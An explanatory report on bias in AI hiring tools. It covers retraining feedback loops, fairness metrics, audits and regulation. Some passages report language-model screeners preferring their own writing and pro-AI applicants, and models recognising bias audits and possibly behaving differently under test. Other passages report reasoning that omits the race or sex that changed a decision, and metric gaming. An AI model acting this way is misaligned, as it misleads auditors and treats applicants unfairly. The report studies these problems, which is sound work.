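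This supports giving every group a fair trial, but few employers could follow the method literally. With two groups and 20,000 total hires, the schedule in the proof requires around 3,000 hires from each group in the first round alone. The proof also assumes that the original committee is not too unbalanced. Under the method, the firm eventually stops hiring from the weaker groups, which might make sense for skill sets but not for races or sexes. Faw and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a real committee does not include everyone the firm has ever hired.

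Language models could start a similar loop by selecting people with particular attitudes. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite the introductions of 566 CVs to express different attitudes to AI, leaving the qualifications unchanged. All seven models they tested as screeners chose the version that expressed trust in AI more often than the one that stressed checking its work. With GPT-4o, the trusting version's win rate was 81 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

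They then simulated company boards whose members all had the same attitude to AI. Boards that trusted AI approved 86.5% of proposals with a fatal flaw, compared with 14.9% for sceptical boards, and both kinds approved 97.5% of sound proposals. GPT-4o played the board members and was told what attitude to take, so the board result is weak evidence of how human directors would vote. The hiring result is direct evidence about these screeners.

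### What is known about hiring models in use

Long-run evidence from deployed hiring systems is missing. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) attributes runaway feedback loops to hiring tools at Amazon and elsewhere, but gives no data on how any tool changed over successive rounds of training. Amazon's abandoned tool is a poor example of such a loop, because recruiters reportedly never relied on it alone.

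The closest test is the simulation by Li and colleagues, whose supervised model learned from its own selections and chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. But that result covers the whole test period, so it does not show whether the gap widened with each update. The theory establishes that retraining can enlarge a gap, but not how often or how quickly it does so in real firms.

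### Interrupting the retraining loop

The most direct remedy is to add outcomes that do not depend on the model's selections. Exploration produces some, and so would hiring some people by a route that ignores the model. In the urn model, the effect depends on how much weight the employer gives to this outside data. With success rates of 10% and 11%, the group with the lower rate should have 47.6% of the balls. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives these long-run shares:

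| Weight of outside data | Long-run share of the 10% group |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% |

Ensign and colleagues stress that outside data weaken the loop but do not remove it. When the true rates are this close, however, even a small amount of outside data prevents the worst outcome. The calculation assumes the outside data are accurate, which would not be true if, say, they came from employees recommending their friends.

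Taori and Hashimoto prove a similar limit. If training adds at most δ to the bias already in its data, and each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the total increase in bias never exceeds

δ × (m + k) / m

If δ is one percentage point, the limit is five points when people label a fifth of the new examples and two points when they label half, however many rounds follow. In the experiment with photographs of activities, δ was about 20 points, so the limit was too high to be useful. The limit also applies only to how far a model drifts from the human labels, which may themselves be biased.

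An employer without outside data can reweight its own. Ensign and colleagues suggest keeping each record with a probability equal to the other group's chance of selection. If 90% of interviews go to group A, the employer keeps 10% of group A's successes and 90% of group B's. In their simulations, this brought the urn's proportions close to the true rates. This method cannot help a group the employer never interviews, because there are no records to reweight.

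Employers can also audit each new set of hires before using them as training data. They could check whether a group's share of hires has fallen since the last version of the model, and whether people the model rated highly are doing better work. The second check needs a measure of performance that does not depend on colleagues' opinions, since affinity bias would affect those too. None of these studies tested such audits in a firm.

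One satisfactory audit would not be enough, because gaps between groups can appear later. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) models two identical groups competing for places on a programme, such as college, that improves people's prospects. In the model, selection is perfectly accurate and fair, and successful people make the next generation of their group more likely to succeed. Gaps still appear by chance, especially in small populations, but they fade and later return. If the leading group gets even a slight extra advantage, such as better connections, a chance gap can become permanent.

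### Applicants who write for the screener

Applicants can create a second loop by adapting to the screening model. Language models make this easy, and an applicant may use the same model as the employer.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether this gives an applicant an advantage. They took 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools became common and removed the summary at the top of each. Several language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B, wrote replacements based on the rest of the CV. Each model then received only its own summary and the human one, in random order, and chose the better.

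Xu and colleagues found a self-preference of 67% to 82% in the five larger models after adjusting for measurable features of the writing, such as length, tone and vocabulary. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so 82% means that GPT-4o chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. Two smaller models had self-preferences of 28% and 12%, and the smallest had none.

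Part of the preference could still reflect clearer writing that the adjustments missed, so Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The three models they checked usually chose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the original. However, each comparison had only three judges, who saw 30 pairs each.

The results were less consistent when a model compared its own summary with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own writing by 12% to 15.5% after the adjustments, while GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's writing over its own. Measured against the human judgements, no model had a statistically significant preference for its own writing over another model's.

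Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations. Each pool held ten CVs, a human and an AI version for each of five candidates, and the evaluating model chose four. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in business jobs such as sales and accounting. If these figures are relative increases, the AI versions took about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places on average, compared with two in an even split. Elsewhere, however, Xu and colleagues use "more likely" for a difference between probabilities. If they do so here, the AI versions took about 2.6 to 3.5 places.

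### How much the choice of model matters

A screener usually sees more than a summary. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 newer models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators had only the letters, those by the most favoured model gained 0.45 points on average, and those by the least favoured lost 0.53. When the evaluators also had the CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12. For comparison, strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points when scored on their CVs alone.

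A small average effect can change a decision near the cut-off. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to moderate candidates because of the models the candidates used. The two small models that applicants could run free on their own laptops did worst, so the disadvantage could fall mainly on people who do not pay for a better one. Pagan and colleagues trace most of the differences to style, including how closely a letter matched the job advertisement and how easy it was to read. AI wrote all the letters, so the experiment does not measure how people who write their own fare.

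Xu and colleagues suggest that repeated hiring could lock in the style of whichever model is most popular. Applicants would copy the style that gets interviews, and employers would come to see it as a sign of a good application. Neither study followed applicants or employers over time, so this part of the loop remains a prediction.

### Reducing self-preference

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they instructed the model to consider only the text's quality and ignore whether a person or an AI had written it. In the second, they took a majority vote among the main model and two small models with little or no self-preference.

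| | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote reduced self-preference more, but it may have done so largely by adding noise. If the two small models had voted at random, GPT-4o's self-preference would still have fallen from 82% to about 41%. An employer would need to check that the vote also picks better candidates. Choosing a different evaluating model is not a simple solution either. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the evaluator most affected by the choice of writing model when it was given only letters, but the least affected when it was also given CVs.

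### Whether cover letters still carry information

Even with a neutral evaluator, a good letter may now be a poor guide to its writer's ability. Economists call a good letter a costly signal if good candidates find it easier or more worthwhile to write one. The signal weakens when AI lets everyone produce a good letter with almost no effort.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short projects. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $26. Well-tailored proposals also predicted that the worker would complete the job. After the models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted completion.

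*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.8 million bids on the same website around April 2023, when the site introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically. Workers who used the tool sent proposals that were 1.31 standard deviations better tailored, and those who had previously written the least tailored proposals improved most. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, may have caused some of this fall, since it also affected proposals written without the website's tool.

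Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal completely by building a model of the market before AI and removing written proposals from it. In this simulation of the extreme case, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion after the tool's launch, though they call this result preliminary.

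AI can also make some applications more informative. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) ran experiments in which job applicants and entrepreneurs had access to ChatGPT. This made employers and investors 4% to 9% less accurate at judging them overall, but more accurate at judging people from countries where English is not the main language, perhaps because their written English no longer hid their ability.

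### Evidence that is harder to imitate

Employers can respond by relying on information that a language model cannot write for the applicant. On Freelancer.com, they relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past work on the site. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between reputation and hearing back from an employer rose by 22%.

Reputation is hard to fake, but it is a poor substitute for the information that proposals used to provide. Galdin and Silbert estimate that all the characteristics employers could observe, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability that proposals had revealed. Reputation also depends on having been hired before, so it favours established workers over newcomers. An employer who uses reputation to avoid relying on AI-written applications therefore relies more on past selections, which can strengthen the retraining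 loop.

A supervised work test would measure ability more directly and give newcomers a chance, if they can get to it, but none of these studies tested one. A little evidence suggests that effort still helps even in AI-written proposals. Cui and colleagues found that when a worker spent one standard deviation longer editing the tool's draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, which is about two thirds of the average rate for such proposals. They compared proposals by the same worker, so differences in ability between workers cannot explain the difference, but people may spend longer on jobs that suit them.

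## How bias in a hiring model is measured

An employer who retrains a screening model, or changes the evidence it uses, needs to know whether the gap between groups is growing. There are several ways to measure this gap, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model because they compare different things.

### Impact ratios and chance

The impact ratio requires only the number of people in each group who applied and who passed. Suppose a model passes 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.8. If the model passes 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the ratio is again 0.70, but a difference of three people could easily be due to chance.

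The standard check for luck is a z-test, which Bommasani and colleagues write as

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the share selected from both groups together. If the model treated the groups alike, a gap with a z of 1.96 or more, in either direction, would occur about 5% of the time. The larger example has a z of about 3.0 and the smaller one about 0.96. At these selection rates, the gap becomes statistically significant with about 84 applicants per group, so a small employer could have a serious disparity for years without the test detecting it.

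At very large employers, even a small difference in pass rates can be statistically significant. If a model passes 50% of 10,000 men and 47.5% of 10,000 women, z is about 3.5 even though the ratio of women's to men's pass rates is 0.95. Requiring both a low ratio and a significant z avoids flagging a difference this small.

Neither number reflects who was qualified, and both depend on applicants stating their sex or race. Suppose the records show that 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women passed, a ratio of 0.90. If another 100 women left the question blank and only 20 of them passed, the true ratio is 0.73. In the pymetrics data, about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Pooling many jobs can also hide a disparity in one of them.

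### Errors among qualified applicants

Equal opportunity is a measure that compares how often qualified people from each group are selected. A stricter version, equalised odds, also compares how often unqualified people from each group are selected. In the following example, a model gives each applicant a high or low score, and the employer selects everyone with a high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
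|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 50 | 32 |
| High scores | 50, of whom 40 are qualified | 20, of whom 16 are qualified |
| Low scores | 50, of whom 10 are qualified | 80, of whom 16 are qualified |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Qualified applicants selected | 80% | 50% |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 20% | 6% |

A qualified person in group A has an 80% chance of being hired, compared with 50% in group B, which is a large failure of equal opportunity. The employer would not see this gap because it learns outcomes only for the people it hired (the selective labels problem), and 80% of those people turn out well in both groups.

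To measure equal opportunity, an employer would have to explore, or estimate the missing outcomes as Li and colleagues did. Most employers do neither. Without such evidence, a claim that a hiring model has equal error rates deserves suspicion.

### Calibration, and why the measures conflict

A model is calibrated if applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. The model in the table is calibrated because, in both groups, 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are qualified.

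It still fails equal opportunity, and correcting that would mean treating applicants with identical scores differently. To give qualified people in group B the same 80% chance of being accepted as those in group A, the employer would have to accept about 48 of group B's 80 low scorers while rejecting every low scorer in group A. About 38 of the 48 would be unqualified, which would raise the share of unqualified applicants accepted in group B to 62%, compared with 20% in group A.

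Xiao cites proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova that equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration are often incompatible when a larger share of one group is qualified. Better prediction resolves only part of the conflict, because a perfect model would make no errors in either group but would still select 50 people from group A and 32 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.64. If the same share of each group were qualified, a model could satisfy all three measures.

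It therefore matters a lot whether the recorded difference in qualification is real. Calibration is particularly easy to achieve with a biased label. In the earlier example of biased recruiters, the model that could detect group membership was perfectly calibrated to "was hired", even though the two groups would have done the job equally well.

### Amplification

None of these measures separates the bias a model copied from the bias it added. Amplification does, by comparing the model with its training data:

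amplification = gap in the model's selections − gap in the training data

The same recruiters hired 20% of group A and 10% of group B, while the model that could detect group membership recommended 30% and 0%. The gap between the groups grew from 10 to 30 percentage points, so the model's amplification is 20 points. Amplification is zero for the model that copied every decision and −10 points for the one that used only qualifications.

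Zero amplification is a low standard if the recruiters were biased. The measure can also mislead when the model and the recruiters select different shares of applicants. Suppose recruiters passed 50% of group A and 40% of group B, while a stricter model passes 10% and 5%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5, so amplification is −5, but the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Comparing the model and the recruiters at the same overall selection rate avoids this problem. Outsiders can rarely calculate amplification, because it requires the vendor's training data.

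### Matched-résumé audits

A matched-résumé audit can measure bias without judging who is qualified. The auditor submits copies of the same résumé that differ only in a name or some other signal of group membership. The copies list the same qualifications, so a consistent difference in the response must come from the signal.

Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. In the best-known experiment, which Bertrand and Mullainathan published in 2004, employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively White names about 50% more often than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of roughly 3.2 percentage points.

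The method suits language models because an auditor can submit tens of thousands of applications cheaply. But it misses disparities caused by differences between real CVs, such as a penalty for career breaks, because both copies of each CV describe the same career. It also cannot test a tool that uses neither names nor CVs, such as a game-based assessment.

Names are imperfect signals too. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that make decisions about people, two models rated names without any other information. They classified people with Hispanic names as foreign-born in 70% and 100% of ratings, compared with at most 10% for Black and White names. A model that penalises Hispanic names could therefore be responding to presumed immigration status as much as to ethnicity.

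### Audits that disagree about direction

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on applications for about 6,000 real American job adverts. Each model read 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name, and decided whether to offer each applicant a phone interview.

Only pairs in which the two names get different answers affect the result. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, output yes for only the White name in 953 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing many models.

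The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers trying to make models behave better first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. That is plausible, but the experiment included only one model from the older generation and did not examine how developers trained the later ones.

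In another audit, *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five older models to estimate a salary for each version. All five gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether the model was told to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with fairness training.

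These versions also differed in wording. Male versions contained words such as "decisive" and female ones words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people tend to describe men and women. The researchers used 300 of the CVs and four of the models to separate the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap. A large part of the gap was therefore a response to wording, which a woman could in principle change if she knew about its effect.

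The most recent models seem to respond less to names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking them to rate, accept or rank applicants for jobs, loans and medical attention. About two of the 36 planned comparisons should look significant by chance alone, and none remained significant after correction for this. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by only 0.2 percentage points. In *AgentFairBench*, however, four of 34 results remained significant after correction, and White men's names scored lowest in all four.

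In Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, being listed first among four candidates improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. This was about twice the largest effect of race, although the difference between the two was within the margin of error. An employer who tries to prevent bias from names but always lists applicants alphabetically may therefore leave the larger bias uncorrected.

### How the test affects the result

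Small changes to the task can bring a gap back. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that telling models not to discriminate worked in simple prompts. They then kept the warnings and added realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture. Mistral Small 24B's gap in interview rates grew from 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

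Asking the three larger models to reason before answering removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates restored it. Across all conditions, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black or female candidates. An audit that uses a lenient, simple prompt can therefore miss substantial bias that appears in more realistic use.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which changing the apparent race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it did not reveal the bias. They were able to reduce the gaps between groups by changing the models' internal calculations. They averaged a model's internal values over text about each group and took the difference as a "direction" that represents race or sex. During screening, they moved every value along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps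 fell below 2.5 points, while scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points. This method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model does not have.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and asked what the request was for, the models identified a test of bias 89% of the time without prompting. They also ranked all four candidates equal every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the equal rankings are not evidence of a hidden preference. The researchers therefore relied on disguised comparisons, in which qualifications also varied. The models identified these as bias tests without prompting only 2% of the time.

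Together, these audits are decent evidence that recent general-purpose models do not consistently penalise Black or female names. They are weak evidence about any particular hiring product, because a vendor that trains a model on an employer's past decisions can reintroduce the recruiters' preferences, and none of these experiments tested such a model.

### Whether a neutral screener can judge applicants

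A screener that picked candidates at random would pass every matched-résumé audit, because it ignores everything on the résumé, including the name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) asks whether some apparently fair screeners are neutral for a similar reason.

Webster tested 13 versions of eight public AI services on three invented CVs, each submitted under 18 different names and once with no name. The bias had no consistent direction. One version of Mistral's LeChat scored an HR manager's CV 6.3 points lower out of 100 with a White man's name than with none. A version of Gemini scored an underqualified applicant's CV between 8 and 24 points lower with names from any group, so having a name at all seemed to count against the applicant.

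The fast version of Grok looked the fairest, but it barely distinguished between candidates for an HR manager's post. For two of the three CVs, its average score for each group's names was the same as its average with no name. Webster then submitted the CVs for the wrong jobs. For the HR post, Grok gave 92 to the HR manager, 92 to a call-centre manager who had applied for a job in fraud prevention, and 89 to a finance manager. The fast version of ChatGPT gave them 83, 61 and 24.

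Another test used two CVs for a job as finance director, both from service workers with no experience in finance. One was full of financial terms in absurd contexts, such as overhearing customers discuss working capital. Grok gave the ordinary CV a score of 15 and the absurd one 92. ChatGPT gave both low scores.

Grok did reject the ordinary service worker, but it appears to have been matching vocabulary rather than judging experience. These were free services from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. The tests are still useful because an employer can run them in an afternoon by submitting a few CVs for the wrong jobs. Until the tool has passed them, a small gap between groups is weak evidence of fairness.

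### When the fairness measure becomes the target

An impact ratio is itself a proxy for fair treatment, and an employer or vendor who optimises it hard enough can raise it without treating anyone more fairly. Xiao reports that some vendors, including pymetrics and HireVue, design their systems to keep selection rates within the four-fifths threshold. This need not be harmful, and the earlier examples of unequal accuracy show that it can be done with very little loss of quality. It becomes dangerous when a vendor meets the ratio by whatever method is easiest.

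Suppose an employer selects the best 20% of group A with an accurate test and a random 20% of group B. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If quality follows the same standard normal distribution in both groups, those selected from group A average 1.40 and those from group B average 0. The strongest people in group B were no more likely to be selected than the weakest. If the next model is trained on the job performance of the people selected, it will also learn to score group B lower.

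A system can also satisfy the ratio for the groups in the report while failing others:

| | Men | Women | Selection rate by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 40% |
| Black | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40% |
| Selection rate by sex | 40% | 40% | |

The ratios of pass rates by race and by sex are both 1.0, but Black women and White men pass at 60% of the rate of Black men and White women. There could be further gaps by age and disability that nobody has measured.

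*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) discusses "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the most flattering result. Suppose the true selection rates are 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76. A random sample of 200 people from each group would show a ratio above 0.8 about a third of the time. An auditor who can choose the best of five such samples will get a ratio above 0.8 about 86% of the time. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, because the audit was selected for its high score.

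Publishing every sample would prevent this trick. To guard against the others, an employer needs to measure job performance as well as the ratio, and to check groups that the vendor did not optimise for.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates.

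The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by race and sex. For a tool that gives scores, it reports the share of each group scoring above the overall median, but employers may use a cut-off far from the median. In the earlier example where a model measured one group less accurately, both groups had the same median, so an audit would report an impact ratio of 1.0, even though the ratio at the strictest cut-off was 0.18.

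This law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although the figure might help a rejected applicant sue under another law. This law also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy, and *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the test a "disparate impact audit" because it covers only one kind of bias.

For that study, student investigators looked for audits on employers' websites. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of the employers had open jobs in the city, and the students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to applicants. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that their software is not covered. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no public collection of audits, and some employers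 replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

In the *Null Compliance* sample, 96% of the impact ratios exceeded 0.8. This share may be misleadingly high, because employers with poor results have a reason to stop using a tool or decide that the law does not apply to it. Gerchick and colleagues also show that many tools could fall below 0.8 once the audits account for applicants with missing demographic data.

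The state comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article. The city received only two complaints in two years. One possible reason, according to the comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, is that applicants often do not know that an employer has used AI to screen them.

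The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the responsible agency to enforce its rules more aggressively in general, with more money and staff.

### Federal, state and European rules

US federal law relies mainly on investigations and lawsuits rather than published audits. Under the long-standing doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group, even without intent to discriminate. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). An executive order cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act, so rejected applicants can still sue. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that the software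 company Workday must face class claims over its screening tools. Employers therefore have less reason to fear a federal investigation, but they may still need measurements of bias in court.

States have been moving in the other direction, though unsteadily. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on high-risk AI, including AI used in hiring, but in 2025 its legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. California regulators were scrutinising hiring tools more closely by July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026). Dates and duties have changed often enough that an employer should check the current text of each state's rules.

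The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so it requires a formal assessment before use and continued monitoring afterwards. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

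## One vendor screening for many employers

Auditors and courts mostly examine employers one at a time. But many employers buy their screening software from the same few vendors, so an applicant may meet the same mistake at several of them. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, a term from a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan. By May 2023, according to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue. One reason for such concentration, according to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), is that few organisations have the resources to build their own systems.

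Employers can make similar decisions about applicants even when their models differ. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that when systems share components, such as a vendor's training data or a test that every applicant takes, more people will be rejected by every employer they apply to.

### How an applicant's chances stop being separate

Suppose every employer rejects 40% of its applicants. If the employers decide independently, someone who applies to five of them has a chance of 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of being rejected by all five. If they all use the same model with the same cut-off, the chance is 40%, because all five applications get the same result. In an intermediate case, a fifth of applicants might face an 80% chance of rejection at every employer while the rest face 30%, which also averages 40%.

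| How the employers decide | Rejected by one employer | Rejected by all five | Rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| With partly similar results | 40% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| With the same model and cut-off | 40% | 40% | 40% |

No employer could tell from its own records which row applied. The middle row could also mean either that a fifth of applicants are less able than the others, or that they are just as able and the same error counts against them each time.

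*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by another, even if every firm ranks candidates identically. If each firm hires the best candidate who is still available, the strongest leave the pool and later firms hire from further down the list. Ten firms with one vacancy each hire ten people whether or not they share a ranking, so monoculture changes who goes without a job rather than how many do. This argument doesn't apply to an applicant below a fixed cut-off, because a score of 0.45 fails a cut-off of 0.5 even after stronger candidates have found work.

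A shared screening system may be unfair to the people it keeps rejecting, even if it is accurate overall. *Algorithmic Pluralism* attributes this view to the philosophers Creel and Hellman, who object to exclusion on a large scale. An applicant who loses one job to a model's mistake can apply elsewhere, but that is little help if the other employers' models make the same mistake.

### Following applicants across employers

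Researchers rarely see what happens when the same person applies to different companies. Bommasani and colleagues could because pymetrics, the vendor of game-based assessments, gave them its records for 156 employers. Pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not edit or veto the findings. More than half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. Most of the jobs were white-collar, but about one application in eight was for manual work such as moving materials.

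Twelve of the pymetrics games were the same for every position, and the company stored each person's results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a cold would therefore be assessed on the same bad results by every pymetrics client they applied to in that period, even if the employers used different models.

The researchers found 42 models that more than one employer used. Very few people applied to two employers that used the same model, so most of the overlap they studied comes from different models evaluating the same stored results.

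Pymetrics also tried to remove bias from each model before clients used it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The games contained no overt information about race or sex. Pymetrics' own researchers had reported pass rates across all applications and found no disparity large enough to draw scrutiny.

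### Why pooled results hide disparities

Combining jobs can make two large disparities disappear. In this example, 100 people from each group apply for each job:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 | 30 | 0.5, against group B |
| Job 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.5, against group A |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

Pooling can also produce a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose one job has a selection rate of 60% for both groups, and another has a rate of 20% for both. If 80 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B apply for the first job, and the rest apply for the second, the pooled selection rates are 52% and 28%. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although the ratio within each job is 1.

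US guidelines call for checking each job's selection process for adverse impact, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions. They left out positions with too few applicants who had stated their race.

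| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% | 0.80% | 0.46% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% | 1.56% | 0.82% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% | 2.03% | 1.09% |

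The pooled rates give impact ratios of 0.90 for Black applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants, both above the 0.8 threshold. Yet about a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with an adverse impact against them. If those positions had recommended every group at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed.

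Chance is unlikely to explain most of these results. The 82 positions with an adverse impact against Black applicants each received about 490 applications from them, which is enough to measure a pass rate fairly well. Without the correction for multiple tests, 17.6% of positions would have an adverse impact against Black applicants and 8.5% against Asian applicants.

The figures are even higher when race and sex are considered together. Only 1.75% of positions had an adverse impact against women as a whole, but 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with an adverse impact against Black women. Some of this increase may be an artefact of the method, which compares each group with whichever group did best. Dividing applicants into more and smaller groups makes it more likely that the best group did best partly by luck, as in the optimizer's curse.

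Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why models built to avoid adverse impact still produced it. One possibility is that a job's applicants differed from the people in the data pymetrics used to check its model. A model that selects two groups at equal rates in one sample may not do so in another.

The size of the problem is also uncertain because most applicants did not state their race. The researchers expect their counts to be too low, because they could not test positions where few people stated their race and could not count everyone affected at the positions they did test. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who state their race do better or worse than those who don't.

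These results show another weakness in New York City's audits. The city's rules let a vendor give an auditor historical data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues note that the official sample calculation appears to merge all the data. They recommend measuring each position separately. That works well for jobs with thousands of applicants, but other positions may have too few applicants for a useful test. An auditor would therefore do best to report results for each position alongside the total.

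### Rejection from every position

Systemic rejection means that an applicant is turned down for every position they apply to. Some of it will occur by chance. If three positions have rejection rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, and the decisions are independent, someone who applies to all three has a 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6% chance of being rejected from all of them. Bommasani and colleagues calculated this baseline from the rejection rates of the positions that people applied to, then compared it with the observed rate of systemic rejection.

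Systemic rejection was more common than the baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. As a rough comparison, if rejections were independent and every position had the overall average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people would have been rejected from all four positions and about one in 6,000 from all ten.

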